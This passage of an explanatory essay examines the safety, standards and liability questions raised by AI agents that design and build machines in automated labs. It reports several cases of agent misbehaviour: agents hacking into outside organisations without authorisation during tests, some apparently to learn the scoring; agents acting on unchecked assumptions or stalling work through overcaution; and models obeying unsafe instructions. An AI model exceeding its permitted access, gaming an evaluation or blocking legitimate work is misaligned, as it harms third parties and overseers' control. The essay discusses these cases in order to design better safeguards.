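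This laboratory reached the highest level of freedom to act, but it could only choose what kind of tube to make. That limit probably explains much of its success, because the researchers could check the printers, the press and the safety arrangements once for thousands of similar objects. AutoFac, the robot factory that Nitschke and Howard proposed, would have to repeat those checks for every new kind of robot.

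### One approval for a whole night

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise tried in Toronto, in which a person approves limits instead of individual actions. The team connected an agent to an instrument that separates the components of a liquid and identifies them by mass. People had prepared 28 small reactions to find which chemical worked best for making a dye. A researcher approved the objective, the method, the permitted samples and the number of measurements. The agent then chose the order of measurements, interpreted the results and decided which samples to repeat. Its longest period without a message from the researcher was almost eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

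The agent could not control the instrument directly. Separate software checked each request and refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One was an attempt to start a measurement before the researcher had enabled the agent to act, and three were repeated requests that could have turned into an endless loop. After the first of these refusals, the agent posted its request for the researcher to review.

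This arrangement weakens the argument from speed, because a single approval was enough for a night's work. But the interface had no way to amend an approved limit. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every sample measured and to raise the limit from 20 measurements to 30, so the team wrote the new number straight into the record and bypassed the approval step. The change was harmless, but people will often bypass a safeguard that doesn't allow for ordinary changes of plan.

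Nobody tested the emergency stop during the campaign. The checks covered only whether a request was allowed, not whether the chemistry was dangerous. Similarly, a printer that accepts any part that fits on its bed doesn't check whether the part is dangerous.

### A laboratory that makes its own parts

*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents do more. Given a scientific goal, the system works out what the laboratory lacks and develops the missing procedures or equipment. In one case, a device for stirring and illuminating samples had no holder to keep the vials in place. The system designed a holder with three openings, prepared the file and printed the holder. A robot arm used a camera to find the holder on the print bed, carried it to the device, adjusted its position above the slot and pressed it in with a closed gripper. Two arms then passed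 a vial between them and put it in the holder, and the device stirred the liquid for 60 seconds.

The system designed, made, installed and used a part, which covers most of the proposal's loop. But the part was a small holder that doesn't move, and its failure would do almost no harm. The example therefore shows that the stages can work together, but it is little evidence of how often they would for a machine that lifts loads.

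Bai and colleagues found that their agents read documents and ran programs too fast for anyone to inspect the work continuously. Some agents acted on assumptions they should have checked, while others were so cautious that they held up the work. Disagreements between agents sometimes went on until a person settled them. People also had to supply facts the sensors missed, such as how far a needle should go into a vial.

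Their answer was to let an agent explore and then save the successful procedure as an ordinary program. The program runs without the language model and calls it only when something unexpected happens. They did this for speed, but it should also make review easier, because people can read and test a fixed program. In another experiment, the system froze a reviewed list of 236 laboratory commands by recording the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The equipment would then reject any altered version. A workshop could protect an approved winch design in the same way, so that an agent could not change it, even to improve it, between approval and printing.

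*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes that laboratories expand a system's freedom only after it has shown competence, and reduce it automatically after an accident until somebody has found and fixed the cause. This is sensible for repeated work but harder to apply to a system that invents machines, because 300 safe lifts by one winch show very little about whether the next machine will be safe.

### The incidents of 2026

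During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone's authorisation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the test's scoring worked. Also in July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations, again without authorisation, during misconfigured evaluations.

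These were intrusions into computer systems during tests that encouraged hacking, so they don't show how often a design agent would misuse a printer. But in both cases, the barriers around the agents didn't hold as the testers had intended, so a workshop shouldn't assume that an agent can't reach a machine just because nobody meant to connect them. Approval by a second agent is also weaker protection than it seems if agents can join in one another's plans. Misuse of a machine could also permanently injure someone, which can't be undone the way a company can change its passwords and restore its files after an intrusion.

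The agent's permission to act should depend on something the agent can't change. For a robot arm, this could be a key switch on the wall or a guard that cuts the motor's power when somebody opens it.

### Stops, guards and limits

Engineers have long protected people from machines that can't recognise danger, and most of their methods work the same way whoever designed the machine. A fence keeps people out of reach. Speed limits reduce the energy of a collision, which falls to a quarter when the speed halves. Force sensors stop a robot arm when it touches something unexpected. Bai and colleagues used speed limits, force-triggered stops and a separate control that let a person halt the whole experiment.

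An emergency stop has to suit the machine. Cutting the power immediately is right for a saw, but a winch without a ratchet could then drop its load. The control system may have to bring such a machine to a safe position before cutting the power. An agent that designs a machine therefore also has to design a safe way to stop it.

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, received a major revision in 2025. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) explains that one part is for companies that make robots and the other is for companies that install them in a working cell with tools, fences and conveyors. According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, the new version has lighter requirements for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard. It also includes rules for robots that share a space with people. These robots may let a person guide the arm by hand, slow down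 or stop when somebody approaches, or limit the force of any contact by design.

The second method requires calculating the necessary distance. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while its arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The sensors need 0.1 seconds to detect the person, and the arm then needs 0.4 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.5, or 0.8 m. The arm covers 0.1 m before it brakes and 0.2 m while braking. The robot must therefore start reacting when the person is at least 1.1 m away, plus a margin for errors.

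If an agent then prints a heavier tool for the arm, and braking takes 0.8 seconds, the distance rises to 1.94 m. The old setting is now unsafe, although nobody has changed the robot or its program. New tools also affect force limits, because the same push does far more harm through the tip of a hook than through a padded gripper. A safety assessment covers a particular arrangement of equipment, and an agent that makes its own tools keeps changing that arrangement. One remedy is to assess a range of tools in advance, with a maximum weight and no sharp edges, and to reject any design outside that range.

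Standards New Zealand's *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) doesn't cover robots used underwater or in space, the two settings that Nitschke and Howard suggested for the autonomous factory AutoFac.

### Testing whether robots recognise danger

A force sensor can't detect that a robot is about to put a metal bowl in a microwave oven. Researchers call avoiding this kind of hazard semantic safety, because it depends on knowing what objects are and what they are for. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark to test semantic safety in AI models that control robots. The researchers also had a model write "constitutions", sets of rules for a robot's behaviour. The best alignment rate with these rules was 84.3%, higher than with no rules or with human-written rules, but about one judgement in six was still wrong.

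*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents the second version, which covers text, images and video. Models still had trouble respecting the physical limits of a particular robot. Small models and those with little time to compute usually did worse, which is a weakness because a robot near a person often has to decide very quickly.

The paper expresses the hope that closing these gaps will let AI systems meet the standards for safety controls, which limit how often a protective function may fail dangerously. A common requirement for industrial robots is less than one such failure in a million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years. Engineers instead reach such figures by combining simple parts whose failure rates are known and duplicating the important ones. Nobody has a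 comparable method for a language model, so a higher benchmark score would not be enough to meet the standards.

Training a robot to do its job better doesn't necessarily make it safer. *HazardArena* (2026) compares pairs of situations that have the same layout and need the same movements, but only one situation in each pair is dangerous. Models trained only on safe tasks handled objects better but didn't learn to avoid the dangerous version, so they could become more effective at causing harm. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tested eight models that turn images and instructions into movements. More varied training made their movements safer, but the models still often failed to complete the task.

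Bai and colleagues cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions, and conclude that safeguards must not depend on the model refusing. This seems right for any system that controls equipment. A model's judgement is still useful for hazards that no sensor can detect, as long as a fence or force limit remains in place when the judgement is wrong.

### Who answers for a harmful design

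If the winch drops its box on somebody, no court can make the agent pay damages. In the European Union (EU), the machine's manufacturer bears most of the responsibility. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use counts as a manufacturer. A workshop that has an agent design and print a winch would therefore have to assess the risks and document the design, even if it never sells one. The regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation exempts machines specially built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, which may cover some of what a self-building laboratory makes.

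The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that stops a machine when it detects a hand. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties for AI in products until 2 August 2028. The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) also moves most of the technical requirements for AI in machinery out of the AI Act. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. EUROGIP notes that the effect of this change will depend on what the Commission writes.

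These rules cover AI that forms part of a machine or its safety system. A winch with a motor, a ratchet and no software probably falls outside them even if an AI system designed every part. The manufacturer still has its ordinary legal duties, much as if a person had designed the winch.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person can get compensation by proving that a product was defective and caused the harm, without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software as a product, along with digital manufacturing files, which contain the information a 3D printer or milling machine needs to make an object. A company that sells a faulty file for a winch can therefore be liable when the printed winch hurts someone, and a company that sells access to the design agent might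 be liable too. Someone who shares a file for free, outside any business, is not liable under the directive.

Two further provisions matter for unfamiliar machines. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect when the injured person shows that it is likely. However, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would not cover an agent's failure to consider a second layer of cord on the drum, because engineers already know that cords pile up.

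In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether information can be a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guidebook to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. A file that controls a 3D printer seems closer to a chart, though a court could decide otherwise. Many states also require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Design agents may make this easier to show, since a lawyer could use one to generate safer designs.

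In both systems, it will matter who approved what. Liu and colleagues' software records each request and links it to a logged-in user. But if that user approved only a range of designs, a court will still have to decide whether that meant accepting every machine in the range.

### Misuse

All these safeguards are designed for users who want a safe machine. But people have been sharing files for 3D-printed guns since at least 2013, and lawmakers in several US states have proposed that printers should detect and block attempts to print them. Design agents make such attempts harder to detect because they can produce new designs that aren't on any list of known files a printer might check.

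Critics doubt that screening would work well enough. A printer is given only a shape, and many harmless tools contain tubes, springs and levers. Suppose one print job in 100,000 is for a weapon part, and a screening program catches 95% of these while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the rest. In a million jobs, it would catch nine or ten weapon parts and block about 5,000 harmless jobs, so only about one blocked job in 530 would be for a weapon part. Owners can also replace the software on many printers, so the check might have the least effect on people determined to avoid it.

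The other main objection is about privacy. Thorough screening might require printers to send an outside company every file, including designs for unpatented inventions and for medical devices shaped to fit one person's body. Checking files on the printer would avoid this, but a small printer has limited computing power and would need regular updates.

A company that runs a design agent is better placed to detect misuse than a printer is. It can see the request, the design and the simulated tests, which show what the machine does as well as what it looks like. It could refuse to design weapons and still help with a tube for a bicycle pump. But such screening would give the company access to its customers' inventions, and it would not cover people who run an open model on their own computers.
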